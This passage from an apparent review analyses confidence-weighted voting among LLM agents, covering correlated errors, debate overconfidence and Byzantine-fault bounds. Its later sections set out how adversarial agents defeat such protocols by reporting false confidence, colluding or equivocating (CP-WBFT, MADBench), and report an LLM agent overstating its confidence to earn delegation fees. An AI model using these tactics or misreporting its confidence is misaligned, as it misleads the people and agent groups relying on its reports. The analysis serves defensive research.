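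They also show how far agent accuracy and group accuracy can differ. In the chain, four of the seven agents still hold the wrong answer when the group returns the right one. The second stage averages over all agents, including those with no direct link, so somebody has to collect every agent's answer and confidence. A fully decentralised group would need extra messages to do this, and a hostile agent could alter the answers it passes on.

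### What the probes measured

On XSTest, the prompt had agents rate whether they *should* give a helpful answer, on a scale from "should definitely NOT answer" to "should definitely answer", rather than how confident they were in their answer. An agent can be certain that a question deserves an answer and still answer it badly, so its score is weak evidence of whether neighbours should copy it. This may be why the protocol did so poorly on XSTest.

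The scale also favors agents that comply with harmful requests. An agent that rightly refuses such a request should report a low number, and one that wrongly complies should report a high number, so CP-WBFT would spread the harmful answer. The test of stated confidence could not reveal this because all ten of its XSTest questions were harmless.

A similar doubt applies to the hidden-level probe. Its XSTest labels probably recorded whether the prompt was safe, although Zheng and colleagues describe them as recording whether a response was appropriate. The reported figures imply that both Llama models had exactly 70 positive labels among 126 test items, which would be a coincidence if each label depended on the model's own response. Those 70 labels are 55.6% of the items, the same as the share of safe prompts in XSTest as a whole (250 out of 450).

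A probe trained on such labels learns to recognise safe prompts rather than good responses. Five of the ten XSTest questions in the hidden-level test were unsafe. On those, a correct refusal would probably score lower than a compliant answer, because it would look more like the response to an unsafe prompt. The protocol should then have chosen the wrong answer on some of them, but the paper reports 100% accuracy and gives no details that would explain it.

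The group was right on all ten CommonsenseQA questions, which is surprising because the best probes that Zheng and colleagues list for CommonsenseQA have AUROCs between 0.575 and 0.719, where 0.5 is chance. If the right answer gets the higher score 72% of the time, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%. At 0.67, the AUROC of the Llama 3.1 probe with the highest accuracy, the chance is about 2%. On GSM8K, where the AUROC was about 0.92, the same calculation gives about 43%, so ten out of ten is unremarkable.

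This is only a rough calculation, because an AUROC measured across one model's answers may not carry over to a comparison between two models. The Llama 3.1 probe might simply produce higher scores than the Llama 3 probe. In that case, the group would follow Llama 3.1 every time and score 100% on these questions, even with probes that knew nothing about correctness. (The probe figures themselves need some caution. For different probes of Llama 3.1, they imply that the model was right on anything from about 65% to 74% of the same test questions.)

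Another possible explanation is that the ten questions were in the probes' training data. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers held them out. CommonsenseQA's official test set has no public answers, so Zheng and colleagues took the questions for the stated-confidence test from the training and validation sets. The questions for the hidden-level test also had to come from a set with public answers. The network that scored them had more than 130,000 weights, enough to memorise many training examples despite the measures against overfitting. It could do much better on questions it was trained on than its AUROC on new ones suggests.

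For GSM8K, the risk depends on where the ten questions came from. The reported probe accuracies correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 1,319, the size of the full test set, so the researchers apparently tested the probes on every test question. According to the appendix, they also used test accuracy to decide when to stop training and to rank the layers, although the main text mentions validation accuracy. If the ten questions came from the test set, they slightly influenced the choice of probe, and if they came from the training set, the probe may have learned from their labels directly. At least one question in the stated-confidence test, about the flowers in Mark's garden, is a training question according to the copy of GSM8K on Hugging Face. That does no harm there, since stated confidence needs no probe training, but it shows that the researchers did not use only test questions.

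A clean test would use randomly chosen new questions, fit and select the probes without them, and include cases where either model is right. The AUROC on GSM8K suggests that the hidden-level probe would still carry useful information there, but the published group results don't show how much.

### Why no rule can beat perfect imitators

A general argument shows that six agents out of seven could defeat CP-WBFT, or any other rule, if they imitated honest agents well enough. Take a question whose answer is either 12 or 18. One agent supports 12 and six support 18, all with equally good reasoning and equally high confidence. Two situations could produce these messages:

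- The answer is 12. The single agent is honest, and the other six are Byzantine and send exactly what honest agents would send if the answer were 18.
- The answer is 18. The six agents are honest, and the single agent is Byzantine and sends exactly what an honest agent would send if the answer were 12.

The group receives the same messages in both situations, so its rule returns 12 with the same probability, q, in each. The rule is right with probability q in the first situation and 1 − q in the second. A rule that is always right against six imitators must therefore always be wrong against one.

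Knowing the number of Byzantine agents doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the group knows that exactly one of its seven members is honest, and the question has at least seven plausible answers. The six Byzantine agents can each support a different wrong answer, with the same quality of argument and the same confidence as the honest agent. The group then can't use arguments or confidence scores to identify the honest agent. If each agent is equally likely to be the honest one, any rule for choosing an answer is right at most one time in seven.

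The argument assumes that the group has only the agents' messages. A member that can solve the problem itself, or a record of who was right before, can help the group tell a correct agent from an imitator. So can a probe that a trusted party runs on each agent's model, provided that a hostile agent can't produce activations that look like those of a right answer. In CP-WBFT's test, the confidence that the Llama 3 agents reported was enough to distinguish them. In the carnival example, their own probe gave their answer a confidence of 0.005, and a competent imitator would have reported a higher value.

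For the same reason, the 85.7% figure doesn't contradict the one-third bound, which covers the worst that Byzantine agents can do. All seven agents in the test followed the protocol, so there were no Byzantine faults by the classical definition.

In the pilot, a group of seven traditional agents, three of them malicious, returned the right answer on the complete graph, although the classical bound for seven agents without signatures is two malicious members. A four-to-three majority was enough because the malicious agents gave everyone the same wrong answer. To refute the bound, a protocol would have to work whatever those three agents did. CP-WBFT has no defence against a member that sends 12 to some peers and 18 to others. It also relies on confidence reports, which Lee and colleagues note are open to manipulation.

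## Confidence weighting among honest agents

The test of CP-WBFT did not establish whether confidence weighting beats a majority vote when no agent lies. Other studies have made that comparison, or a similar one, with honest agents. Most report gains of a few percentage points at best, and the gains shrink or reverse when agents make the same mistakes.

### Votes among samples of one model

The simplest test takes several answers from one model and lets them vote. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, gave each sampled answer a confidence score c_i and a voting weight of

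$$w_i=\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

The setting T controls how much confidence counts. A very large T gives all samples the same weight, as in a majority vote, and a T close to zero gives nearly all the weight to the most confident sample. Suppose two samples answer 18 with confidences of 0.5 and 0.6, and one answers 12 with 0.9. The answer 18 wins with 59% of the weight at T = 1, but 12 wins with 94% at T = 0.1. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T separately for each model and type of score, using a labelled tenth of the data.

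In tests of nine models on four sets of reasoning questions, the best confidence score for weighting votes was P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. With ten samples, weighting by P(True) made the vote 1.1% more accurate in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 70.8%. The reduction in computation was larger, since a plain majority vote needed 18.6 samples on average to match ten weighted ones.

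A confidence score's usefulness in the vote depended on how well it separated right from wrong answers to the same question, not on how well calibrated it was. When the model stated its confidence as 1 or 0, the calibration error after rescaling was 0.005, the lowest of the four methods, but this score helped the vote least. P(True) had an error of 0.030 and helped most. In pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher P(True) 62.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the 1-or-0 score.

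*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) applies weighted voting to long chains of reasoning, called traces. Its confidence scores come from token probabilities, averaged over the whole trace or over selected parts, such as the end. The method can also discard all but the most confident traces before the vote. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tried such scores with 128 traces per question and found that they barely changed the results of majority voting. Keeping only the top 10% of traces made a difference but worked less well than in the original tests. The original tests started with 512 traces, so filtering left about 51 votes, compared with about 13 in the later tests.

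### Showing confidence to other agents

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) combined answers from different models by a confidence-weighted vote. ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 each gave an answer, an explanation and a stated confidence. They then read one another's responses and revised their own for up to three rounds. The group chose the answer with the highest total of f(p_i) over the agents that gave it, where p_i is agent i's confidence and f is a fixed function that rescales it.

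ReConcile beat earlier debate methods by up to 11.4%, but the weighted vote contributed little. The discussion stopped as soon as all three agents agreed, and weights could not change a unanimous answer. Chen and colleagues say that an unweighted majority vote also worked well and that the vote weighted by rescaled confidence was only slightly better. They considered using different models critical to the result.

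*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) tests what happens when debaters can see one another's confidence. In its system, ConfMAD, two agents answer separately and then speak in turn for two rounds. Each message contains reasons, an answer and a confidence score. Before the debate, Lin and Hooi calibrate each model's scores with Platt scaling, which replaces the raw score s with 1/(1 + e^−(As+B)), where A and B are fitted on labelled questions. If the agents still disagree at the end, the system takes the more confident agent's answer.

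The table shows accuracy for GPT-4o-mini paired with one of two partners, using stated confidence and Platt scaling. The fourth column is the average accuracy of the two debaters' final answers, which equals the expected accuracy of picking one of them at random.

| Partner and task | Better model alone | Debate without confidence | Average debater, with confidence | More confident debater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
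| LLaMA 3.1 70B, BIGGSM | 62.8% | 62.1% | 64.0% | 65.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B, Big-Bench Hard | 71.8% | 73.0% | 75.9% | 76.7% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B, MMLU | 82.0% | 78.3% | 82.1% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B, MATH | 60.0% | 69.3% | 72.9% | 72.5% |
| Phi-4, BIGGSM | 76.0% | 69.3% | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| Phi-4, Big-Bench Hard | 71.8% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 78.1% |
| Phi-4, MMLU | 78.2% | 80.5% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| Phi-4, MATH | 73.0% | 75.5% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

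ConfMAD was 3.6 points more accurate on average than debate without confidence. About 2.9 of those points came from better final answers by the debaters, and only 0.7 from following the more confident debater. So confidence was useful mainly during the discussion, when agents could use it to decide whether to change their minds. The baseline is weak because two agents that disagree have no majority, so Lin and Hooi picked one of their answers at random.

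### Training agents to use confidence

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem by Choi, Zhu and Li that gives a reason debate might need confidence scores. If identical agents treat every answer they read as equally good evidence, debate does not change their expected belief in the right answer.

The theorem can be illustrated with an urn in which six balls represent an agent's belief in the right answer and four its belief in the wrong one. The agent reads a peer's answer, which is right with probability 0.6, and adds one ball for that answer. The right answer's expected share is then 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 60%, the same as before. If right answers instead come with a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones with 0.6, and the agent adds that fraction of a ball, the expected share rises to 60.6%, and further rounds raise it again. Zhu and colleagues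 prove that this upward drift occurs whenever more confident answers are more likely to be right.

They then trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to state a confidence from 0 to 10 and to take other agents' confidence into account. One reward is highest, on average, when the stated confidence equals the model's chance of being right. A second reward, for correct answers, teaches the model when to follow its peers. Five copies of a model debated for five rounds, and an ordinary majority vote on their final responses decided the group's answer.

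This beat a majority vote on the initial answers in 11 of 12 comparisons across six benchmarks and two models. The differences ranged from −0.1 to 6.2 points and averaged 1.9. But the majority vote came from the untrained models, so some of the gain may be due to training in general. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version to pick the best answer without a reward for confidence. When both versions started from deliberately varied answers, the one with confidence was 1.4 points more accurate on average.

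### Combining scores from before and after a debate

When two agents debate and each answers twice, the group has four answers and four confidence scores. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) studies how to combine them. Its main method first chooses one answer from each agent, keeping the later answer only if the log-odds of the agent's confidence have risen by more than a threshold learned from labelled data. For example, a rise in confidence from 0.70 to 0.75 adds 0.25 to the log-odds, so with a threshold of 0.5 the method would keep the agent's first answer.

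The method then combines the two remaining answers. If they differ, the more confident agent wins. If they match, the group's confidence comes from adding the log-odds:

$$c=\frac{c_1c_2}{c_1c_2+(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}$$

A second method, weighted stream voting, lets all four answers vote with their log-odds, each multiplied by a learned weight.

Elahi and colleagues tested 30 pairings of models and tasks, and compared each method with the single agent that had done best on validation data. Their methods changed F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by between −0.9 and +3.8 points, depending on the dataset. Plain debate raised F1 by 4.4 points on MMLU but lowered it by 3.3 to 8.2 points on the other four datasets. So their methods mostly prevented the harm that debate does on ambiguous tasks, such as judging an author's stance. They improved the final confidence score more consistently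 than F1, and a better confidence score helps a system decide when not to answer.

Elahi and colleagues also tested their own version of ConfMAD. It scored within one point of plain debate on every dataset, so it lost F1 on the same four. The benefit Lin and Hooi found may therefore depend on their models, tasks or prompts.

### One mistake counted three times

The log-odds rule assumes independent votes. Suppose three copies of a model answer a yes/no question, and each says yes with a confidence of 0.95. Each vote gets a weight of 2.944, for a total of 8.83. If the votes were independent, the odds that yes is correct would be 19³, or 6,859 to 1. But if the copies always give the same answer, the second and third add no evidence, and the odds remain 19 to 1.

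Suppose four agents with independent errors say no, each with a confidence of 0.9. Their log-odds total 8.79, so the log-odds rule still returns yes. Counting the copies as one witness gives odds of 6,561 to 19, or about 345 to 1, in favour of no. A simple majority also returns no. Confidence weighting therefore made the group's decision worse here, even if every agent was perfectly calibrated.

Agreement among copies of one model is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the agreement among a model's samples with the accuracy of their majority answer. The two were positively correlated in all twelve test settings, but the correlation never exceeded 0.6. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

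### How often different models share mistakes

Groups of different models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard with more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

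The difference matters when a group treats matching answers as evidence. Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly, and whether one is right doesn't depend on whether the other is. If they pick wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 87% of the time. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of their joint errors, the figure falls to 79%. It falls further if the same questions are hard for both.

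Models from the same company shared slightly more errors, but accuracy mattered more. On Helm, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts that two models from different companies, each with accuracy one standard deviation above average, will give the same answer on 74% of the questions they both get wrong. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this agreement, since two good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

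Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

Adding more models with correlated errors eventually stops helping. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, analyse yes/no questions with a statistical model in which every LLM's chance of error depends partly on a shared difficulty. If each is right with probability α and the underlying correlation is ρ, the error rate of an unlimited number of LLMs approaches

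$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, the group is still wrong 11.7% of the time. At a correlation of 0.2 the floor is 3.0%, and at 0.8 it is 17.3%. These figures already assume the best possible way of combining the votes.

### When most people are wrong

Shared mistakes can also make the wrong agents the most confident ones. Koriat (2012) studied this with people in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* He paired people who had answered separately and took the more confident member's answer to each question. The selected answers were more accurate than those of the pair's better member when most people knew the answer, but less accurate when most people were wrong. Koriat's explanation is that confidence reflects how widely people share an answer, rather than whether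 it is correct.

Suppose 70% of people choose the right answer to a question, and when two people disagree, the one with the more common answer is more confident 65% of the time. Both members of a random pair are right 49% of the time, and they disagree 42% of the time. The more confident member's answer is therefore right in 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.65 = 76% of cases. If 70% choose the wrong answer instead, the more confident member's answer is right in only 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.35 = 24% of cases, compared with 30% for one person chosen at random.

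LLMs could fail in the same way on a question with a common misconception. An average such as the 62.3% that Taubenfeld and colleagues measured can hide questions on which wrong answers consistently score higher than correct ones.

On those questions, the process Zhu and colleagues describe has the opposite effect. If agents give wrong answers with a confidence of 0.9 and right ones with 0.6, the right answer's expected share in the urn falls from 60% to 59.4% in one step. Their theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that confidence correlates with correctness.

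### Confidence that rises during debate

Debate can raise models' confidence without making them more accurate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, both debaters privately stated their chance of winning. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two chances should average 50%.

The models' average confidence that they would win rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end of the debate. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chance of winning above 75%. Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the prompt stated that their chance was exactly 50%, their confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

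Prasad and Nguyen measured how confident models were of winning an argument, not how confident they were that an answer was correct. They also assigned each model a side, which may have encouraged it to defend that side whatever its opponent argued. Agents that work together on a mathematics problem might behave differently. If their confidence in an answer did rise in the same way, from 72.9% to 83.3%, an agent's log-odds weight would increase from 0.99 to 1.61 without any new evidence.

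Agents can reasonably become somewhat more confident when they find that they agree, but a vote after the discussion can then count the same evidence twice. Suppose two agents independently give the same yes/no answer with a confidence of 0.8. The odds are 4 to 1 for each and 16 to 1 for both together, so after comparing answers each can correctly report about 0.94. If the group then adds their log-odds, it gets 256 to 1 instead of 16 to 1.

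Elahi and colleagues found signs of such overcounting when they combined scores. They multiplied the total log-odds by a factor w, chosen to best fit labelled data. The best w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. When two agents agree at 0.95, the median w reduces the group's confidence from 0.997 to 0.979. The factor improves calibration, but it cannot change which answer wins because it shrinks both sides equally. To fix the earlier vote of three copies against four independent agents, the group would have to reduce the weight of the copies alone.

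### Recording confidence before the discussion

Agents can avoid double counting if each submits its answer and confidence before seeing anyone else's. The software only has to store the first responses and withhold them until all have arrived. The student groups that Meyen and colleagues studied did no better with discussion than with this method.

Lin and Hooi's data also suggest that early scores are more informative. For cases where one agent was right and the other wrong, they counted how often the right agent was more confident. With GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU, using Platt-scaled token probabilities, that share fell from 66.8% before the debate to 57.5% after one round. With raw token probabilities, it fell from 60.8% to 27.3%, so the wrong agent was usually more confident after the round. However, the before and after figures cover different sets of questions, because the debate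 had settled many of the disagreements, and those that remained were probably harder.

Ignoring the debate would also discard useful information. When Elahi and colleagues combined only the pre-debate scores, the resulting confidence was significantly worse than with their full method. A group can instead keep the scores from both before and after the debate, and use labelled questions to learn when to accept a revised answer. Neither approach removes mistakes that the agents shared from the start.

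### Choosing agents that make different mistakes

Greater diversity addresses shared mistakes more directly. Using models from different companies is not enough, because such models share many errors in Kim and colleagues' data. Measuring which models fail together requires labelled questions. Turkmen and colleagues use such data to build a group one model at a time, adding the model whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer. If errors were independent, choosing the most accurate models would be best.

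The paper illustrates the difference with a medical question. Four models from different families, with an average accuracy of 72%, gave the right answer as a group. A group of GPT models averaging 81% got it wrong because nearly all of them made the same error. This is a single selected example, but the paper's method also beat choosing the most accurate models across three datasets.

Mixed groups that vote by confidence also need a common scale for their scores. Lin and Hooi found that a poor correction could undo the benefit. On Big-Bench Hard, one correction method lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores so much that it was less confident than Phi-4 even on questions where only GPT-4o-mini was right.

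Zhu and colleagues get more variety from a single model by sampling ten answers and starting the debate with five that differ as much as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five from 79% to 91% for Qwen, and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The method needs no labelled data, but it discards evidence. If seven of the ten samples answer 12 and the others each give a different wrong answer, the debate starts with only two votes for 12. On the full MMLU test, debate that started with varied answers and used no confidence scores was about two points less accurate than a majority vote for both models.

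### Predicting what others will answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a rule for cases where the majority is wrong. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The group then chooses the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Suppose a group must say whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and 60% say Sydney. Those people expect 90% of the group to agree with them. The 40% who say Canberra know that Sydney is a common mistake and expect 70% of the group to make it. The average prediction for Sydney is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%, far above its 60% share of the votes. Canberra gets 40% of the votes against a predicted 18%, so the rule chooses Canberra. The rule works without an answer key or confidence scores, but only if a minority know the answer and can foresee the majority's mistake.

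Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted the rule to LLMs without asking them for predictions. They had the same models answer many questions and recorded how often each pair agreed. They used these rates to calculate how one model's answer predicts another's. This version did worse than a majority vote, so they reversed it and called the result *inverse surprising popularity*.

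For yes/no questions with the options in random order, the original rule reduces to weighting agent j's vote by 1 − q_j and the inverse rule to weighting it by q_j, where q_j is the average rate at which agent j agrees with the others. When errors are independent, accurate agents agree with others more often, so the inverse rule gives them more influence. But both rules use averages over many questions, so neither can detect that a particular question is misleading, as the people who answered Canberra could.

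With four strong models, the inverse rule improved on a majority vote by 0.5 to 1.1 points on three datasets. Ai and colleagues did slightly better on two of the three by estimating each model's accuracy from the agreement rates and then applying log-odds weights. This raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on a set of human preferences and from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU, where the best single model scored 91.0%. Neither method needs labels, but both need the same models to answer a large batch of questions.

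The inverse rule can make shared errors worse, because copies of a model agree with one another. Suppose three identical agents always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time. Two other agents are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each copy has an average agreement rate of 0.78, and each of the other two has 0.59. The copies always win under the inverse rule, as they would in a majority vote, so the group is right 60% of the time. The original rule gives the copies a total weight of 0.66 and the other two 0.82. The two better agents then win whenever they agree, so the group is right 83% of the time.

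Real models are less extreme. When Ai and colleagues used eight models, two from each of four families, the inverse rule still beat the majority vote by 0.4 to 1.0 points. But the four added models were weaker, and both rules were less accurate with eight models than with the original four on all three datasets.

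## What an adversary gains by lying about its confidence

The agents compared so far reported their confidence honestly, even when it was badly wrong. An adversarial agent can report any confidence it likes, 0.999 as easily as 0.6. How much it gains by lying depends on the voting rule.

Suppose four honest agents answer a yes/no question correctly, each with a confidence of 0.8, while one or more adversarial agents support the wrong answer and overstate their confidence. In a simple majority vote, four adversarial agents would tie and five would win.

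### What a false report is worth

Under the log-odds rule, each honest agent has a weight of 1.386, for a total of 5.545. A single liar that reports 0.99 has a weight of 4.595 and loses. If it reports 0.999, its weight is 6.907 and it wins alone. In general, a liar that reports r defeats k honest agents with confidence c when

$$\frac{r}{1-r}>\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^k$$

Here the right-hand side is 4⁴ = 256, so any report above about 0.996 is enough. Adding honest agents raises the threshold, but an adversary can always report a confidence above it. Ten honest agents at 0.8 would still lose to one report of 0.9999999.

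Adding up confidences gives a liar much less influence. A report of 1.0 counts as only 1.25 honest votes at 0.8, so three liars lose to four honest agents by 3.0 to 3.2, and it takes four liars to win. On a yes/no question, an honest agent's confidence in its answer shouldn't fall below 0.5, so a liar never counts as more than two honest votes. Open questions offer less protection, because an honest agent may have a confidence of only 0.2 in its best guess, and a liar then counts as five such agents.

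A liar gains the most under the other two rules. Whether the highest average confidence wins or the most confident agent decides, one liar at 1.0 beats any number of honest agents at 0.9. A report of 0.91 would also be enough. If the liar can read the other reports first, it can go just above the highest of them, and a filter for implausibly high scores wouldn't catch it.

An adversary can also gain by understating its confidence. Suppose a protocol picks the answer with the highest average confidence. Six honest agents answer 12 with confidence 0.9, and a seventh mistakenly answers 18 with confidence 0.8. An adversary that votes for 12 with confidence 0 lowers the average for 12 from 0.90 to 0.77, so 18 wins. Under the yes/no log-odds formula, voting for the right answer with confidence 0.01 has the same effect as voting for the wrong one with confidence 0.99. A protocol can prevent this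 by treating negative weights as zero, but it then loses the information in honest reports below 0.5.

### What a cap costs

The obvious defence for the log-odds rule is to cap confidence. If the cap is 0.9, a liar's weight is at most 2.197. Two liars then have a total weight of 4.394 and lose to the four honest agents at 0.8, who have 5.545, but three liars win with 6.592. A cap helps little under rules that choose the answer with the highest single or average confidence. One liar at 0.9 still beats any number of honest agents unless at least one of them also reaches the cap (or, with averages, all of them do).

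The cap also limits honest experts. Suppose one agent knows the answer and several others are wrong, each with a confidence of 0.6. The last column of the table shows how many of them the expert can overrule if, like the liars in the middle column, it reports the highest confidence the rule allows.

| Rule | Liars needed to defeat four honest agents at 0.8 | Wrong agents at 0.6 that one expert can overrule |
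| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority | 5 | 0 |
| Sum of confidences | 4 | 1 |
| Log-odds, capped at 0.9 | 3 | 5 |
| Log-odds, capped at 0.99 | 2 | 11 |
| Log-odds, capped at 0.999 | 1 | 17 |
| Highest single or average confidence | 1 | Any number |

The protocol receives the same number from an expert and from a liar claiming equal confidence, so giving more weight to confidence increases the influence of both. A rule that lets one expert overrule five unsure agents also lets one liar overrule them. The liar's advantage is greatest on hard questions, where honest agents are least sure.

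Whether weighting votes by confidence is worthwhile depends on how often agents lie. In the earlier group of one strong voter and four weaker ones, the log-odds rule always follows the strong voter and is right 90% of the time, against 78.6% for a simple majority. Now suppose that the apparent strong voter is a liar with probability a, and that a liar always votes for the wrong option. The log-odds rule is then right with probability 0.9(1 − a). When that voter lies, a simple majority is still right 47.5% of the time, because at least three of the other four voters may be right. The two rules do equally well when a is about 0.19, and above that the group does better by ignoring confidence.

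A group that knows the share of liars, a, could discount every report. If liars are always wrong and choose their scores in the same pattern as honest agents, an answer with a reported confidence of c is right with probability (1 − a)c. With one liar in ten, a report of 1.0 becomes 0.9, which is then the maximum. But liars have good reason to prefer high scores. Suppose that 5% of honest reports are 1.0 and that liars always report 1.0. Of 1,000 reports, 45 of the 900 honest ones and all 100 from liars are then 1.0. At most 31% of these 145 answers are right, so the group should count a report of 1.0 as evidence against the answer. Once the liars realise this, they will report a lower number, and the group's correction will be wrong again.

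An agent doesn't have to be hostile to lie. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a study of when people delegate tasks to AI, an LLM agent earned a fee for each task a user delegated to it. The researchers told the agent its true probability of being correct on each task and let it choose whether to report high or low confidence. It reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true confidence was low. Even where the theory predicted it would always do so, it did so only 72% of the time on average.

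This experiment involved one agent and one user rather than a vote, but an agent that benefits when the group adopts its answer would have a similar incentive to misreport its confidence. Better calibration wouldn't remove this incentive, since the agent in the experiment already knew its true chances.

### CP-WBFT with false confidence scores

CP-WBFT should be easy to attack, because its agents adopt the answer of any more confident neighbour, and the group then follows the answer with the highest average confidence. Lee and colleagues tested it with false scores in a paper released in May 2026 and later revised. Their experiments compare CP-WBFT with their own rival method, which doesn't use self-reported confidence.

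Most of the groups had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. The adversary sent a stored answer that a weak model had given to an unrelated question, and reported a confidence of 1.0. It didn't argue for the answer or try to make it plausible. The table shows the results on a complete graph. Agent accuracy includes the adversary's own answers.

| Questions | Strong model | Agent accuracy | Accuracy of strong agents |
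| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, 100 problems | gpt-4o-mini | 52.7% → 42.3% | 81% → 50% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 68% → 47% |
| Commonsense170k, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 85% → 17% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% → 0% | 78% → 0% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% → 5.7% | 100% → 10% |

AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions. The HMMT group had four strong agents, all copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, three adversaries, and no weak agents. All four strong agents initially solved every problem, so a simple majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by four votes to at most three. After CP-WBFT, the same agents were right on 10% of the problems.

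An agent switches only if a neighbour reports *higher* confidence, so an honest agent that reports 1.0 keeps its answer even when an adversary also reports 1.0, and accuracy need not fall to zero. This probably happened often on MATH, where the weak agents' accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, which suggests that some confident right answers spread. If so, the protocol did most harm to honest agents that reported less than 1.0. Lee and colleagues don't report the honest agents' scores, so this explanation is a guess.

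The number of adversaries and the size of the group made little difference. On a sample of 30 MATH problems, Lee and colleagues replaced the weak agents with more adversaries, and final agent accuracy was 31.4% with one adversary, 30.5% with two and 34.3% with three. With eight honest agents and one adversary, it was 29.6%. This fits a rule under which a single report of 1.0 confidence is enough to cause nearly all the loss in accuracy.

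A graph with fewer links gave only partial protection. On AIME, 21% of the agents' final answers were right, probably because some honest agents had no direct link to the adversary. But the majority answer was still wrong on every problem.

The mixed-group results don't show how much of the loss came from the false score, because there was no comparison in which the adversary sent the same answers with an honest confidence. Some of the damage may have come from weak agents that were honestly overconfident. The HMMT result avoids this problem because the group had no weak agents and the strong ones all started with the correct answer.

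In other respects, the attack was milder than it could have been. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the published averages imply that the adversary's irrelevant answers were right about 36% of the time, whereas an adversary that knew the answers would have been wrong every time. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of adversarial behaviour.

They describe falsifying only self-reported scores and report no test of CP-WBFT's hidden-level probe. Their results therefore don't show how well the probe would resist a lying agent. That would depend on whether each agent runs its own probe or a trusted party runs it.

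### Debate without confidence weights

Adversaries can also do harm in groups that don't exchange confidence scores. MADBench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, measures this harm on 100 factual questions. Five gpt-4o agents debate for one round, then a gpt-4o orchestrator chooses the group's answer. Of the questions the group answered correctly without an attack, the table gives the share it got wrong under attack.

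| What the adversaries do | One of five | Two of five | Three of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agree on one wrong answer | 14.8% | 17.0% | 28.3% |
| Each choose a wrong answer | 7.6% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Send different answers to different peers | not tested | not tested | 5.7% |

The percentages come from only 53 questions, so 28.3% is 15 questions and 5.7% is three. Some changes may also be due to chance, because the agents' answers vary between runs. When the adversaries pursued other goals, such as getting an agent to open a forbidden file, between 1.9% and 3.8% of the answers still turned from right to wrong.

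Equivocation, the behaviour central to the classical impossibility proof, did the least harm to accuracy. It split the adversaries' support among several wrong answers, whereas colluders gave the orchestrator three matching wrong answers. More rounds of debate didn't help against collusion, as the share of changed results was 26.9% with two rounds and 33.3% with three.

Only three of the 92 honest agents that started with the right answer changed sides, which is the 3.26% mentioned earlier. But adversaries can make an honest agent less certain without converting it. In one example, the agents were asked which film has the highest worldwide box-office earnings. Two honest agents answered *Avatar*, and three colluders answered *Avengers: Endgame*. After reading the colluders' responses, one honest agent called the evidence inconclusive and the other called it ambiguous. The orchestrator returned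 *Avengers: Endgame*, citing the agreement of the three colluders.

Confidence weights would not have helped this group. The three colluders already had a majority, and the honest agents would have lost further weight by expressing doubt. An orchestrator that reads the evidence can do better than one that counts votes. In another MADBench example, false documents led three of five agents to name the wrong winner of a Nobel Prize. The orchestrator judged that the sources for that name were unreliable and returned the correct name, which only two agents supported.

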